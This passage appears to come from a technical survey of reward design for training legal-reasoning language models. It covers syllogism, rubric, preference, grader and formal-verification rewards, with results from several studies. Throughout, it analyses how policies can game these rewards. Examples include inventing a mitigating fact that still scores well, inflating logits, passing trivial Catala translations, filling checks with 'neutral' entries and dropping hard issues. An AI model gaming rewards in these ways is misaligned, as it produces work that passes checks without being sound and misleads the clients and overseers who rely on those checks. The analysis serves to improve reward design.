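| Full method | 0.929 | 0.921 | 0.536 | 0.967 |
| Without the structure reward | 0.916 | 0.909 | 0.512 | 0.861 |
| Without the consistency reward | 0.918 | 0.908 | 0.481 | 0.958 |

Removing the consistency reward harmed sentencing predictions the most. That makes sense, since knowing the usual range for a charge helps to predict a sentence, but the improvement in prediction from this reward may have little to do with legal argument.

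The researchers acknowledge that their rewards are proxies that do not capture why particular facts satisfy a statute, and they tested these rewards more thoroughly than the other teams tested theirs. Three legal experts rated the steps in 800 cases without knowing which model had written them. The consistency scores had rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.72 with the experts' ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is encouraging, but some of the correlation may arise because answers with the right charge and sentence tend to score well on both measures.

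In another test, collaborators with legal training changed one decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs, in each of 500 cases. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model changed its answer in the legally expected direction 83% of the time after the full training, and 61% after imitation alone. The examples it imitated mattered just as much. The model that wrote them was given each court's decision and, with an unconstrained prompt, tended to reason backwards from it. When the Qwen2.5 model had learned from examples of that kind, its rate after the same reinforcement learning was only 60%.

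The reward can miss invented facts, as one answer printed in the paper appears to show. A man had pushed his neighbour, who broke a leg, and the court sentenced the man to 12 months. The answer names the right article and charge, starts from about a year, and reduces the sentence to 10 months because the defendant surrendered voluntarily. The printed facts do not mention a surrender. Unless someone shortened them for publication, the policy invented this mitigating circumstance. The answer still scored 1 for the article, 1 for the charge and 0.61 for the sentence.

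### Stopping good steps from offsetting a bad one

SyLeR and JPO add their scores together, so a strong part can compensate for a weak one. In law, a single failed step can defeat the whole argument. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SCPRM*, built a scoring model for a knowledge graph of Chinese criminal law that avoids this. The graph links crimes, legal provisions and penalties, and answering a question means following a path through it. A path of k steps scores

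log(1 − p₁) + … + log(1 − pₖ) + log w

where p is the estimated risk that a step is wrong and w estimates how well the path matches what the question requires.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose the four steps of one path have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.20 and 0.95 of being sound, and the four steps of another each have a probability of 0.70. The first path has a higher average, 0.76 against 0.70, but a lower product, 0.17 against 0.24, because no later step can make up for the weak one. Multiplication also penalises length, since a path of ten steps at 0.95 has a product of only 0.60. The term w is meant to offset this by rewarding paths that get closer to the kind of answer the question needs.

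With an eight-billion-parameter model, the method ranked a sound legal path above an unsound one 88.1% of the time. An ordinary step-scoring model did so 86.7% of the time, but results varied by about two points between runs, so the advantage is uncertain. Without the step risks, the method's figure fell to 78.3%. This is below the ordinary model's score, so the drop shows that scoring steps matters, but not that multiplying the scores is better than averaging them.

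Chen, Liu and colleagues used the scores to guide a search through the graph, not to train the model that answers. A trainer could apply the idea to the deposit case by multiplying the scores for the deadline, the excuse and the calculation. The excuse would be harder to score reliably, since a graph of known legal links doesn't show whether a particular illness was serious enough.

### Rewarding reasoning that raises confidence

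Written reasoning is of little use if the model would have given the same answer without it. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LEGAL∆*, reward reasoning that increases the model's confidence in its answer, an effect they call information gain. They measure confidence with logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them to probabilities:

ΔQ = average logit of the answer's tokens after the reasoning − the same average without the reasoning

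The reward is then

format + correctness × σ(0.2 × ΔQ)

If the reasoning raises the average logit from 12 to 17, ΔQ is 5 and a correct answer earns σ(1), or about 0.73. If the reasoning makes no difference, the same answer earns 0.5.

Information gain would be a dangerous reward on its own, because an argument that the hospital stay was clearly an excuse might raise the model's confidence that the landlord owes nothing, even if that is wrong. Multiplying by correctness mostly prevents this, since a wrong answer earns nothing however persuasive its reasoning. Partial credit weakens this protection, because a half-right answer with a ΔQ of 10 would earn 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44, more than the 0.40 for a fully right answer whose reasoning lowered the average logit by 2.

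Among correct answers, the reward favours the reasoning that most raises the model's confidence in the answer, which may not be the most valid reasoning. Stating the answer at the end of the reasoning would probably raise that confidence. Because ΔQ uses logits, it can also rise without any change in probability. For example, adding 5 to the logit of every possible token adds 5 to ΔQ.

Dai and colleagues report two results that make the worst versions of this less likely. The policy's confidence in answers given without reasoning rose during training, so it was not creating a gain by lowering that confidence. A separate model with 32 billion parameters also assigned a higher probability to the correct answers after reading the policy's reasoning than after reading reasoning from a version trained without information gain. A shift in the policy's own logits can't explain the second result,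 though persuasive but fallacious reasoning could.

The training used 450 examples of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and then about 7,000 questions from Chinese criminal cases and law exams. On tasks like those in training, the average score of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 61.4 to 71.4. For the 14-billion-parameter version, removing information gain lowered the average over five tasks from 73.5 to 70.5. Most of that drop came from predicting prison terms, where accuracy fell from 67.1% to 56.2%. Scores on the other four tasks fell by about one point on average.

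Kang and colleagues also tried this method on their small Qwen2.5 model. The method scored 0.479 for sentencing, better than ordinary reinforcement learning (0.454) but worse than JPO (0.536). They ran the comparison themselves, on data built for JPO.

### A separate score for legal validity

Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unilaw-R1*, gave validity its own term:

0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format + 0.1 × legal validity

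The accuracy and format rewards are each 0 or 1. A model grader, Qwen2.5-7B, scores the legal validity of the reasoning as 0, 1 or 2. Its instructions cover the syllogism, the analysis of every option in a multiple-choice question, and the form and accuracy of legal citations.

The weights make correctness count most. A right answer with worthless reasoning gets a reward of 1.0, compared with 0.3 for a wrong answer with perfect reasoning. But if every answer in a group is right and well formatted, only the validity score differs, and GRPO magnifies even a difference of 0.1.

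The term scores reasoning by whether it agrees with the standard answer, so it does not measure validity alone. A good argument for a defensible alternative could get 0. The grader is also the same model the policy started from, so the two may miss the same errors.

The policy first learned to imitate about 16,500 multiple-choice answers and then went through reinforcement learning on 8,000 questions. Its average on three Chinese legal benchmarks rose from 46.6% to 53.2%, compared with 48.0% for imitation alone and 50.4% for reinforcement learning alone. In the researchers' training curve, the version with the validity reward learns faster and ends with higher accuracy, but they give no figures for the difference. They acknowledge that they did not evaluate the model's step-by-step reasoning, so it is unknown whether the validity reward made the arguments more valid.

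### Testing the rewards on a faulty syllogism

Suppose the court in the deposit case rejected the excuse and ordered the landlord to pay another 1,000. A policy writes:

- Major premise: section 13 doubles the debt of a landlord who returns a deposit late without a reasonable excuse.
- Minor premise: this landlord was in hospital and returned the deposit of 1,000 after 45 days, which was 15 days late.
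- Conclusion: this landlord owes another 1,000.

Both premises are true and the conclusion matches the court's, but the argument is invalid. It lacks the premise that the hospital stay was not a reasonable excuse, so its premises are also consistent with a decision for the landlord. The table shows how each reward, if adapted to tenancy law, would treat this argument.

| Reward | Effect on the faulty argument | Catches the gap? |
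|---|---|---|
| SyLeR | High scores, since the premises resemble the statute and the question, and the conclusion matches the reference | No |
| LexPam | Full marks if the keywords are "late", "excuse" and "doubles" | No |
| JPO | Full marks for outcome, and for structure if each stage is long enough | No |
| LEGAL∆ | Credit for the right answer, scaled by the rise in confidence | Only if the gap makes the model less confident |
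| SCPRM | A low score if the scoring model marks the last step as risky | Possibly |
| Unilaw-R1 | 1.0 for accuracy and format, plus 0 to 0.2 for validity | If the grader notices it |

Suppose a second answer in the same group adds that the landlord could have paid by phone and therefore had no reasonable excuse. LexPam's reward would give both answers the same score, so training would not favour the complete one. Under Unilaw-R1's reward, a grader that noticed the gap in the first answer would put the second answer ahead.

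## Rewards from model graders and written criteria

The grader in Unilaw-R1 has to detect unaided that an argument about the deposit doesn't address the excuse. A lawyer could instead write a criterion before training, such as "explains whether the hospital stay was a reasonable excuse", and the grader would then only have to check whether each answer meets it. A rubric is a list of such criteria. It can cover parts of a legal answer that no database or calculator can check, but the quality of the reward depends on both the criteria and the model that applies them.

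### From criteria to a number

The grader gives each criterion a score p between 0 and 1, often just yes or no. Each criterion also has a weight w, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. The simplest reward is

(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …) / sum of the positive weights

A rubric for the deposit case might give 3 points for stating section 13 with its exception, 4 for applying the exception to the hospital stay, 3 for the right amount, and −5 for citing an invented authority. The faulty syllogism, which skips the excuse, scores 6/10. A complete answer scores 10/10, or 5/10 if it also cites an invented case. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) notes that the usual reward in mathematics is a special case of this formula, with one criterion that a program can verify, and therefore treats rubrics as an extension of such rewards to tasks with several requirements.

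A plain sum can give an answer points it hasn't earned. Suppose an answer claims that section 13 excuses any landlord who is ill, and then applies this imaginary rule carefully to the hospital records. It loses the 3 points for the rule but may get all 4 for the application. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, propose a method called GEAR, which discounts a criterion if another criterion it depends on has probably failed:

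adjusted score = p × (q + (1 − q) × λ)

Here q is the adjusted score of the prerequisite, and λ is the share of the credit kept if the prerequisite fails. They set λ to 0.6 for a weak dependency, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a criterion that applies only if the other is met. If the application depends strongly on the rule, and the grader gives the application 0.9 and the rule 0.1, the application's score drops to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25.

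Lv and colleagues trained two small models with different ways of combining the scores and tested them on PLawBench, a set of practical Chinese legal tasks with expert rubrics. Qwen2.5-7B scored 68.4 with the plain sum, 65.0 with a hard gate that removed all credit after a failed prerequisite, and 75.2 with GEAR. The three methods ranked in the same order for Llama-3.1-8B. The hard gate probably did worst because a single grading error on a prerequisite removes valid credit for later criteria.

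German law exams follow a rule that conflicts with this kind of discount. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, explains that examiners may not count the same error twice. If a student misstates the deposit deadline as 14 days and then reasons correctly from 14 days, the examiner deducts points for the deadline and judges the later steps on the student's own premise. GEAR would reduce the later points too. That may suit a tool for clients, who can't use a conclusion drawn from the wrong rule, but it weakens the reward for reasoning well after an error.

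German examiners must also accept a defensible answer that departs from the model solution. If an answer makes a good case that the landlord paid on time, the excuse never becomes relevant, yet the rubric above would withhold 4 points for leaving it out. The program can avoid this penalty by marking the criterion "not applicable" and rescaling the total, but Nagl points out that a short answer can then get full marks for less work.

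### Criteria taken from court judgments

Experts' time is expensive. For *LexRubric* (2026), a Chinese legal benchmark, three experts worked in turn on each question's reference answer and rubric, and each earned $44 to $74 per question. At those rates, a thousand training questions would cost roughly $130,000 to $220,000.

Models can write criteria more cheaply than experts can. *LegalEvolver* builds 12 rubrics, one for each combination of four search tools and three aspects of a judgment, and scores every search with the matching rubric. But Nagl finds that rubrics written by models are generally worse than those written by experts.

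Lee and colleagues extracted their criteria from the 24,406 Korean district court judgments in their dataset, LEGIT, which covers civil and administrative cases. They left out cases likely to involve judicial discretion, such as claims for pain and suffering, so that each case would have one correct final order. Gemini 2.0 Flash then wrote up the facts and turned each judgment into a tree of issues. The plaintiff's request is at the top, and the parties' arguments are below it, each with the court's conclusion. In an insurance case, for example, the claim depends on whether the policy covers the death, which depends on whether the accident was sudden, fortuitous and external. The median case has seven issues.

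The policy receives the facts and the claim, and has to predict the order and give reasons. A grader then checks the answer against each issue in the tree. The maximum score is 10 points:

- 5 for the correct final order
- 2 × the share of issues that the answer addresses
- 3 × the share of issues that it addresses and decides as the court did

The coverage points don't depend on which side the answer takes, but the other 8 points have the problems that come with using court decisions as labels. When the researchers inspected 50 training cases, they judged 46 fully answerable, three partly answerable and one unanswerable. About 5% of the issues were arguments that the court had rejected for a complete lack of evidence. These arguments had no basis in the facts given to the policy, so it could hardly have predicted them.

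### Agreement between graders and lawyers

To test the scoring, seven Korean lawyers in two separate groups marked answers to 44 cases containing 300 issues in total. Lee and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.87 between the two groups of lawyers and 0.62 to 0.74 between the lawyers and the GPT and Gemini models. It was lower for smaller graders, at 0.53 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.20 for the 4-billion-parameter version.

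The models were also more lenient than the lawyers. They tended to give credit when an answer discussed a legal concept similar to the right one. For example, a model might accept a discussion of who possessed a house when the issue was who owned it. Such leniency is worse in a training reward than random error because it consistently reinforces the same mistakes.

Breaking the task into issues did help. The models agreed with each other less when the researchers had them give each answer a single score from 0 to 10, with the full judgment to consult, than when they scored it issue by issue.

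Other studies show that agreement scores depend on what the graders are compared with. On the American test *Legal Research Bench*, graders agreed with the majority view of three attorneys at 0.71 to 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance. The attorneys agreed with each other at 0.64. A majority of three is steadier than any one attorney and therefore easier to match, so the higher score doesn't mean the graders are better than attorneys. Nagl warns that published comparisons between graders and humans are rarely like for like.

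Task-specific guidance usually improves a model grader's agreement with human markers. Nagl reviews a study of German student exams in which adding a sample solution and a grading scheme raised one grader's agreement from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law. But the same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement, and the study had only 87 scripts.

A model grader can agree well with human graders on average and still make serious errors. In a Polish study, a grader had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis for an exam in public procurement law, yet it gave three judgments written by models 85 to 90 points out of 100. The exam committee had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. A policy trained on that grader would have received high rewards for writing such judgments.

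Model graders may also suppress legitimate minority views. In a Thai bar exam study, examiners disagreed about how to score an answer on a point the grading rules didn't cover. Of 26 model graders, 22 scored in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the defensible minority reading. A policy trained on their scores would get little reward for producing arguments that only some lawyers accept.

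### Training on the issue score

Lee and colleagues used the LEGIT score to train Gemma-3-4B with GRPO, sampling eight answers per case. Gemma-3-27B graded the answers during training and Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the test answers, so that the policy couldn't do well just by fitting the biases of one grader. The average score rose from 4.02 to 4.77, close to the 4.82 that Gemma-3-27B scored without this training. A second policy, rewarded only for the final order, reached 4.31.

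The policy trained on the full score also predicted the final order more accurately than the policy trained on the final order alone. This is likely because, when all eight answers to a hard case predict the wrong order, the issue points still separate better answers from worse ones. Training on the full score took 41.6 hours, compared with 18.6 hours for the final order alone. The researchers ran each kind of training only once, so some of the gap between 4.77 and 4.31 may be due to chance.

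Issue coverage fell, even though the reward gave points for it. The paper attributes this to the policy learning to avoid difficult issues, because addressing an issue wrongly loses more reward than leaving it out. That explanation doesn't match the scoring, which deducts nothing for a wrong conclusion. In a case with seven issues, addressing one wrongly still earns 2/7 of a point (about 0.29), and omitting it earns nothing.

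Omitting an issue could therefore raise the score only if discussing it made the rest of the answer worse. The final order is worth 5 points, so 0.29 points equals a drop of about 6 percentage points in the chance of getting the order right. If the policy has an even chance of deciding the issue correctly, discussing it earns 0.5 points on average, and the drop would have to exceed 10 percentage points. A somewhat smaller drop would be enough if the mistake also led to a wrong conclusion on a broader issue. Effects of that size are possible. The researchers found that models decided a broad issue correctly less often after getting its sub-issues wrong than after ignoring them. But hard cases probably cause mistakes on both the sub-issues and the broad issue, so this doesn't show that omitting the sub-issues would have helped.

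Another possible explanation is the size of the final-order reward. An answer with the right order scores 5 points more than one with the wrong order, while one more correctly decided issue adds at most 0.71. GRPO will therefore mostly reinforce whatever the answers with the right order have in common. If those answers happen to be more focused, coverage falls even though no single issue lowered the reward. The training grader may also have been more generous about coverage than the test grader, which would have weakened the incentive to cover more issues.

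Training a policy on the issue points alone would help separate these explanations. If coverage still fell, the final order couldn't be the cause. Until then, LEGIT suggests that a small reward for required elements of an argument may have little effect when the reward for the result is large.

### Learning a reward from preferences

A grader with a rubric applies written criteria to every answer. A learned reward model works differently. Its developers collect pairs of answers to the same question, mark one of each pair as better, and train a model to give the better one a higher number. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, is

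P(A is preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B))

where R is the number the model gives an answer and σ turns the difference into a probability. If A gets 2 and B gets 1, the predicted chance that A is preferred is σ(1), or 73%. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 to both numbers would change nothing.

A reward model is fast because it produces one number without writing reasoning. It also rarely gives two answers the same score, so GRPO still gets a training signal when a yes-or-no rubric would produce a tie. But the difference in scores may be noise, which GRPO then magnifies. A lawyer also can't tell from a single number which requirement the answer failed.

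Some evidence suggests that graders judge quality better by comparing pairs of answers than by scoring each answer against a rubric. In JudgmentBench, another study that Nagl reviews, attorneys judged answers that researchers had deliberately produced at three levels of quality. The attorneys' pairwise choices correlated closely with the intended order (0.91), while their rubric scores barely did (0.15). GPT-5.4 also did better with pairs (0.38) than with a rubric (0.20). This matters for GRPO, which needs to know only which answers in a group are better. However, the three levels differed in every respect at once. A rubric is most useful when an answer does well on one issue and badly on another, as real answers often do.

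Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *LexReward*, combined the two approaches for Chinese law. With help from legal experts, they drew up criteria in three groups:

- Style covers legal vocabulary, subjective language, linking words, sentence structure and common legal phrases. A program compares statistics for each with those of real judgments.
- Element covers the people involved, the facts, the statutes and the decision. A model grader scores each from 0 to 1 without seeing a reference answer.
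- Chain covers the order, completeness, correctness and non-redundancy of the reasoning. A program checks these if the task has prescribed steps, and a model grader does so if it doesn't.

The researchers had five models answer each training question, scored the answers with these criteria, and paired higher-scoring answers with lower-scoring ones. They used the pairs to train LexRM, a set of reward models with one for each group. The preferences came from programs and a model grader. Lawyers helped write the criteria but didn't choose between the answers.

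LexRM's developers first tested how well the reward models select answers. For style, the reward models had to choose between the reference text and a model's version. For the other two groups, they had to choose the best of five models' answers, and the table gives the benchmark score of the chosen answers. Skywork is a general-purpose reward model that the developers did not train on their legal criteria.

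| Method of choosing | Style | Element | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, or the average of the five models | 50.0 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Criteria applied directly | 79.0 | 60.3 | 47.8 |
| LexRM | 81.8 | 66.3 | 50.5 |
| Skywork (Qwen version) | 78.5 | 68.0 | 50.2 |

LexRM did better than the criteria it learned from, probably because it could separate answers that the criteria scored equally. But Skywork, the general-purpose model, beat it on the element tasks and nearly matched it on the other two. Skywork's lead came mainly from predicting sentences and analysing cases, while LexRM was better at choosing answers with the right statutes. LexRM's result is still respectable because it used much less training data, but a trainer should try an existing reward model before paying for a legal one.

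A weakness of the test is that each of the five answers came from a different model, so a reward model could do well by recognising the strongest model's answers. In GRPO, the reward model has to rank several answers from the same policy, which is harder.

Cai and colleagues then used LexRM for training. They trained a separate version of Qwen3-8B for each of the three groups, using 1,000 questions for imitation and another 1,000 for GRPO. The reward they compared LexRM with measured word overlap for the style group and the correctness of the final result for the other two.

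| Training | Style (out of 10) | Element | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.08 | 57.8 | 53.6 |
| Imitation | 7.32 | 60.6 | 56.0 |
| Imitation, then GRPO with the comparison reward | 8.43 | 60.9 | 55.3 |
| Imitation, then GRPO with LexRM | 8.54 | 66.7 | 56.4 |

The clearest gain from LexRM is on the element tasks, where it improved all five scores in the average. On the chain tasks, the group closest to legal reasoning, the gain over imitation is only 0.4 points. Within that group, the score for finding the right statutes was 39.6, below the untrained model's 42.1. The style result is partly circular because half of the test score, much like the reward, comes from comparing textual features with real judgments.

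The experiment also lacks the most informative comparison, GRPO with Skywork as the reward, so it is unclear whether the element gain came from the legal criteria or from having any decent reward model. The researchers leave training on all three groups together to future work. They tried merging the three reward models into one, but the merged model was much worse at choosing answers for style (69.8) and chain (46.8).

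### A reward for the verdict alone

Feedback from a model can also make a policy worse. In *ReGal*, Nigam, Tyagi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B to predict and explain the outcomes of Indian Supreme Court cases, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method that relies on a critic. The reward, which they describe as AI feedback, came from a small classifier that gave 1 point if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong, without a rubric or a prompted grader. For a second task, summarising judgments, the reward measured the summary's coherence and its overlap with a reference summary.

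The explanations scored 0.50 on a measure of shared words after supervised fine-tuning but 0.19 after reinforcement learning, below the untrained model's 0.32. In a second comparison in the paper, the score fell less, from 0.42 to 0.30. Summary scores fell from 0.44 to 0.41, while the untrained model scored 0.47. The trained policy also generated made-up legal principles and precedents, and one example included a claim that the court had upheld a right to privacy on grounds that do not appear in the judgment.

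Nigam and colleagues list eight possible causes, including the reward model, the settings and the size of the policy. The reward is a likely cause for the prediction task, since it didn't depend on the explanation. The update rule may also have contributed. As printed, it multiplies the probability ratio by the reward instead of an advantage, so a wrong verdict, worth 0, would affect the policy only through the drift penalty. The tables compare wording and meaning with reference texts but don't report the accuracy of the verdicts, which the classifier rewarded. ReGal is good evidence against rewarding a long legal explanation for its verdict alone, but it provides little evidence about rubrics.

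### Lawyers' criteria at a larger scale

The largest experiments with legal rubrics come from companies. In May 2026, Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, released its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB). It contains more than 1,200 tasks, each with a short request like one from a law firm partner, a set of documents and a rubric written by experts. The model has to search the documents and produce finished work, such as a memo. A typical rubric has about 50 pass-or-fail criteria, which cover facts, conclusions, citations, recommendations and formatting.

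Harvey and its partners have published three accounts of reinforcement learning on such rubrics. *Post-Training Open Legal Agents With Baseten Research* describes a short run on a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* covers GLM-5.1, a much stronger open model, and *Tenet Research Preview* covers Kimi K3. The table shows results on tasks held out from training. The runs used different graders and test sets, so the rows can't be compared with each other.

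| Model | Criteria met | Tasks with every criterion met |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.5% → 63.0% | Not reported |
| GLM-5.1 | 85.3% → 91.3% | 5.9% → 12.6% |
| Kimi K3 (Tenet) | Not reported | 10.8% → 19.7% |

The gap between the two columns shows how hard it is to do legal work completely. Even after training, GLM-5.1 met every criterion in only about one task in eight.

Rewarding the finished document also changed how the models did their research. Over 40 training steps, Qwen3.5-9B made 67% fewer keyword searches and read more of the documents in full, as stronger models do, although no part of the reward was for reading. Students at Stanford trained the same model on LAB in 2026 and raised its share of criteria met from 40.3% to 67.5%. However, the untrained model reached 69.1% when given better tools and a fixed working procedure. Much of what such a small model learns from these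 rubrics may therefore be how to organise the work, not how to reason about law. Neither version met every criterion on any of the 188 test tasks.

For Tenet, Harvey and its partner Fireworks trained on about 1,750 tasks for two months, using around 150 high-end graphics processors. The reward combined the share of criteria met, the number of underlying legal issues solved and a bonus for a perfect score. The bonus matters because one missed clause can make a memo unusable, yet meeting 50 criteria instead of 49 barely changes a simple average. When the answers in a group had nearly equal scores, the program graded them again, which reduced the risk of reinforcing a grading error. A small preference for shorter documents discouraged padding.

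Tenet also improved on tests from other companies. Fireworks' *Post-Training Kimi K3 with Harvey for Long-Horizon Legal Work* reports a rise from 58.8% to 74.0% on Mercor's test of corporate law tasks. But Harvey notes that Kimi K3 without this training scored 67.5% in Harvey's software, so training accounts for only about 6.5 of the 15.2 points. On another company's contract negotiation test, run in that company's standard software, the score rose from 49.3% to 55.5%.

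Before training, the model in the GLM-5.1 run sometimes invented documents or findings. Harvey reports that it did so less as training went on, even though the reward didn't explicitly penalise invention. This improvement turned 70 failed criteria into passes, out of about 10,000 in the test. Invention probably fell because many criteria required specific details from the documents, which a model can't supply by guessing. The reward still wouldn't penalise an invented fact that no criterion mentions, so a rubric of this kind needs a separate check on the rest of the answer.

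None of the three accounts reports how well the graders agreed with lawyers. For GLM-5.1, the researchers used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as the standard. Those two agreed on more than 95% of criteria, and the cheaper grader, GPT-5 Mini, matched their shared verdict more than 97% of the time. The 97% figure excludes the criteria on which the two strong models disagreed, which are probably the hardest. It is also less impressive when answers pass most criteria, since a grader that passed everything would agree most of the time too. Applied Compute, which ran the training, graded each test answer three times and averaged the results. That reduces random variation but can't correct a mistake the grader makes every time.

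Harvey also has a commercial interest in the results. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) points out that a market participant built the benchmark. Tests by other companies partly address that concern, but most of them also use model graders. A stronger test would have lawyers compare memos from before and after training without knowing which model wrote which.

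## Rewards from formal verification of legal rules

A model grader may miss the same kind of error every time, and a policy trained on that grader will learn to make it. Formal verification uses a stricter check, a program that applies fixed rules of logic. A language model translates a statute into code, the program tests the code, and the result becomes the reward. Mathematicians already train models this way, and Heydari and Leowald propose doing the same for law.

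### A statute as a program

Their proposal builds on Catala, a programming language for law. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, designed it around a pattern they found throughout legal texts, a general rule followed by exceptions. A Catala program handles each such rule in one of four ways:

- If exactly one exception applies, the program returns the result of that exception.
- If two or more exceptions apply, it reports a conflict.
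- If no exception applies and the condition of the general rule is true, it returns the result of the general rule.
- If no exception applies and the condition is false, it reports a gap.

In the deposit case, the general rule in section 13 is that a late landlord owes 2,000 in total. As an exception, a late landlord with a reasonable excuse owes only 1,000. The last row of the table adds an invented section 14 to show a conflict. This section triples the debt of any late landlord who owns more than ten homes.

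| Landlord | What applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paid on day 45, no excuse | General rule | 2,000 |
| Paid on day 45, with an excuse | One exception | 1,000 |
| Paid on day 20 | Nothing | Gap |
| Paid on day 45, with an excuse, owns twelve homes | Two exceptions | Conflict |

The gap shows the programmer that section 13 depends on section 12, which sets the ordinary debt of 1,000. The conflict shows that someone must decide whether the excuse also protects large landlords. Catala lets the programmer rank the exceptions, but the programmer must base that ranking on the law.

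The program can calculate from two dates that the landlord paid 15 days late, but a person or a language model has to enter whether the landlord had a reasonable excuse.

### The proposed training loop

Heydari and Leowald describe a system with three layers. In the first, a language model translates statutes and precedents into an extended version of Catala, which adds obligations, permissions, prohibitions and more date arithmetic. The second, the kernel, is a small checking program with no language model. It rejects code that applies an operation to the wrong kinds of values, such as adding a date to a sum of money, and looks for gaps and conflicts. It can also prove that a property holds for every input. For example, to prove that a debt is never below 1,000, it has a solver search for an input that makes the debt lower. If no such input exists, the property holds.

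In the third layer, a language model turns the kernel's record of each step into an explanation. A mistake there can't change the verified result, but it can mislead a client who reads only the explanation.

The training reward applies to the first layer, so the policy learns to translate law rather than write legal answers. A translation gets full credit if it passes the kernel's type check and a set of tests, partial credit if it passes only the type check, and zero otherwise. The tests come from legal commentaries and worked examples. For example, if a textbook says that a landlord who pays on day 45 without an excuse owes 2,000, the program must return 2,000 for those facts.

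A separate consistency reward measures whether the sections and exceptions in the code match those in the statute. Another score is based on translating the code back into ordinary language and comparing the result with the statute's text. GRPO then updates the policy, and lawyers review the provisions on which the policy's attempts get mixed results.

The clearest example in the proposal is the calculation of deadlines in German law. The law generally excludes the day of the triggering event, but a period starting on a named date includes that date. If an event on 31 January 2026 starts a one-month period, the period would end on 31 February, so the law moves the end to 28 February. That is a Saturday, so the deadline becomes Monday, 2 March.

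For this program, the kernel would prove that the deadline never falls before the triggering event and that the weekend rule never moves it earlier. Both checks are useful, but neither proves that the deadline is right. If the code wrongly counted the day of the event, a one-month period triggered on 10 March would end on 9 April instead of 10 April. Both proofs would still succeed, and only a test with a known answer would catch the mistake.

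Heydari and Leowald's system is still a design. They trained no model and say they have not compared the system with others. They base their case on the success of similar training in mathematics and on early experiments in translating law into code.

### Ways to satisfy the checker without stating the law

Heydari and Leowald call the reward "non-gameable in the relevant sense", because a sound checker cannot reward anything it can't certify. That is true of the kernel, but it certifies only that a result follows from the code. If the code sets a deadline of 14 days instead of the correct 30, the kernel will certify the wrong debts.

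A policy could also earn points with a trivial translation, such as a program in which every landlord owes 1,000 regardless of the facts. This program contains no type errors, gaps or conflicts, and the debt is never below 1,000. The proposal gives illustrative weights for a finer reward: 0.1 for types, 0.2 for the search for gaps and conflicts, 0.4 for tests, 0.2 for proved properties and 0.1 for matching the structure of the statute. The trivial program could earn 0.5 without passing any tests, while a nearly perfect translation with one type error might earn nothing.

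As a safeguard, the proposal makes the reward positive if the kernel accepts a program and negative if it rejects it. But GRPO compares each attempt with the others in its group, so it can reinforce a failed program that was penalised less than the rest. If a trivial program scores −0.5 and three others score −1, training reinforces the trivial one. Heydari and Leowald would resample groups in which every attempt fails. This works if sampling continues until one program passes, which may take a long time for a statute that is difficult to translate.

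Software verification has a similar problem, because a weak specification is easier to satisfy than a strong one. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to write specifications for computer programs. It counted the specifications that passed the verifier separately from those that were also stronger than the reference specification. A reward for translating statutes into code likewise needs to measure how much of the statute the code captures.

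A translation that is too narrow can also pass the tests. If the commentary discusses only landlords who paid on day 20 and day 45, a program with a 40-day deadline will get both right, and so will one that lists the two examples and their answers. Tests on days 30 and 31 would expose the wrong deadline, and tests that the policy never trains on would expose the list.

Heydari and Leowald accept that code can encode the wrong rule, a problem they call the specification gap, and offer three ways to narrow it. The first is the tests from commentary. The second is to generate hundreds of thousands of further inputs automatically, with a tool like the one Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat (2024) built for Catala and describe in *CUTECat*. Such a tool explores the branches in the code, so it finds gaps and conflicts well, but if the translation leaves out the reasonable excuse, the code has no branch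 for it to explore. The third is to print the code beside the statute so that lawyers can review each paragraph. This is probably the best protection against a missing exception, but it is too slow to score every attempt during training.

They also argue that ordinary legal AI has the same gap and makes other kinds of mistakes. That is a fair reason to prefer verified code when answering a client, but it is less reassuring about training, where a mistake in the tests will push every update in the same wrong direction.

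The consistency reward is of limited help. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine language models turn ten provisions of EU law into decision trees. They matched the parts of each pair of trees and used a solver to find cases that the two would decide differently. Trees with closely matching structures still produced different outcomes in many cases. For example, the models split evenly on whether the EU's AI Act prohibits police from using AI to categorise people by race based on biometric data. Legal commentators also disagree about this.

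The study compared translations with each other, not with the statutes, so it doesn't test the consistency reward directly. But it shows why a matching outline is weak evidence of a matching rule. Its method could also improve training. When two translations in a group disagree, the solver could find a case where they give different results, and a lawyer's answer to that case would become a new test.

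### Open-textured steps

Heydari and Leowald illustrate their structural check for open-textured questions with the US Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce. One branch of the analysis has five factors, including whether the activity is economic and whether its link to interstate commerce is too remote. For each factor, the model must enter "supports", "opposes" or "neutral" and write a justification. The kernel checks that all five entries are present and in the required order.

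A model could enter "neutral" five times with irrelevant justifications and still pass the completeness check. LexPam's keyword reward has the same weakness. Heydari and Leowald acknowledge that the kernel can't evaluate the entries themselves, so the reward for this part of the answer has to come from lawyers or a model grader.

The structure can also contain a disputed reading of the law. The proposed check treats a regulation of non-economic activity as invalid regardless of the other factors. But in *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the Supreme Court declined to adopt a categorical rule against adding up the effects of non-economic activity. An answer that correctly described this point as open might therefore fail the check.

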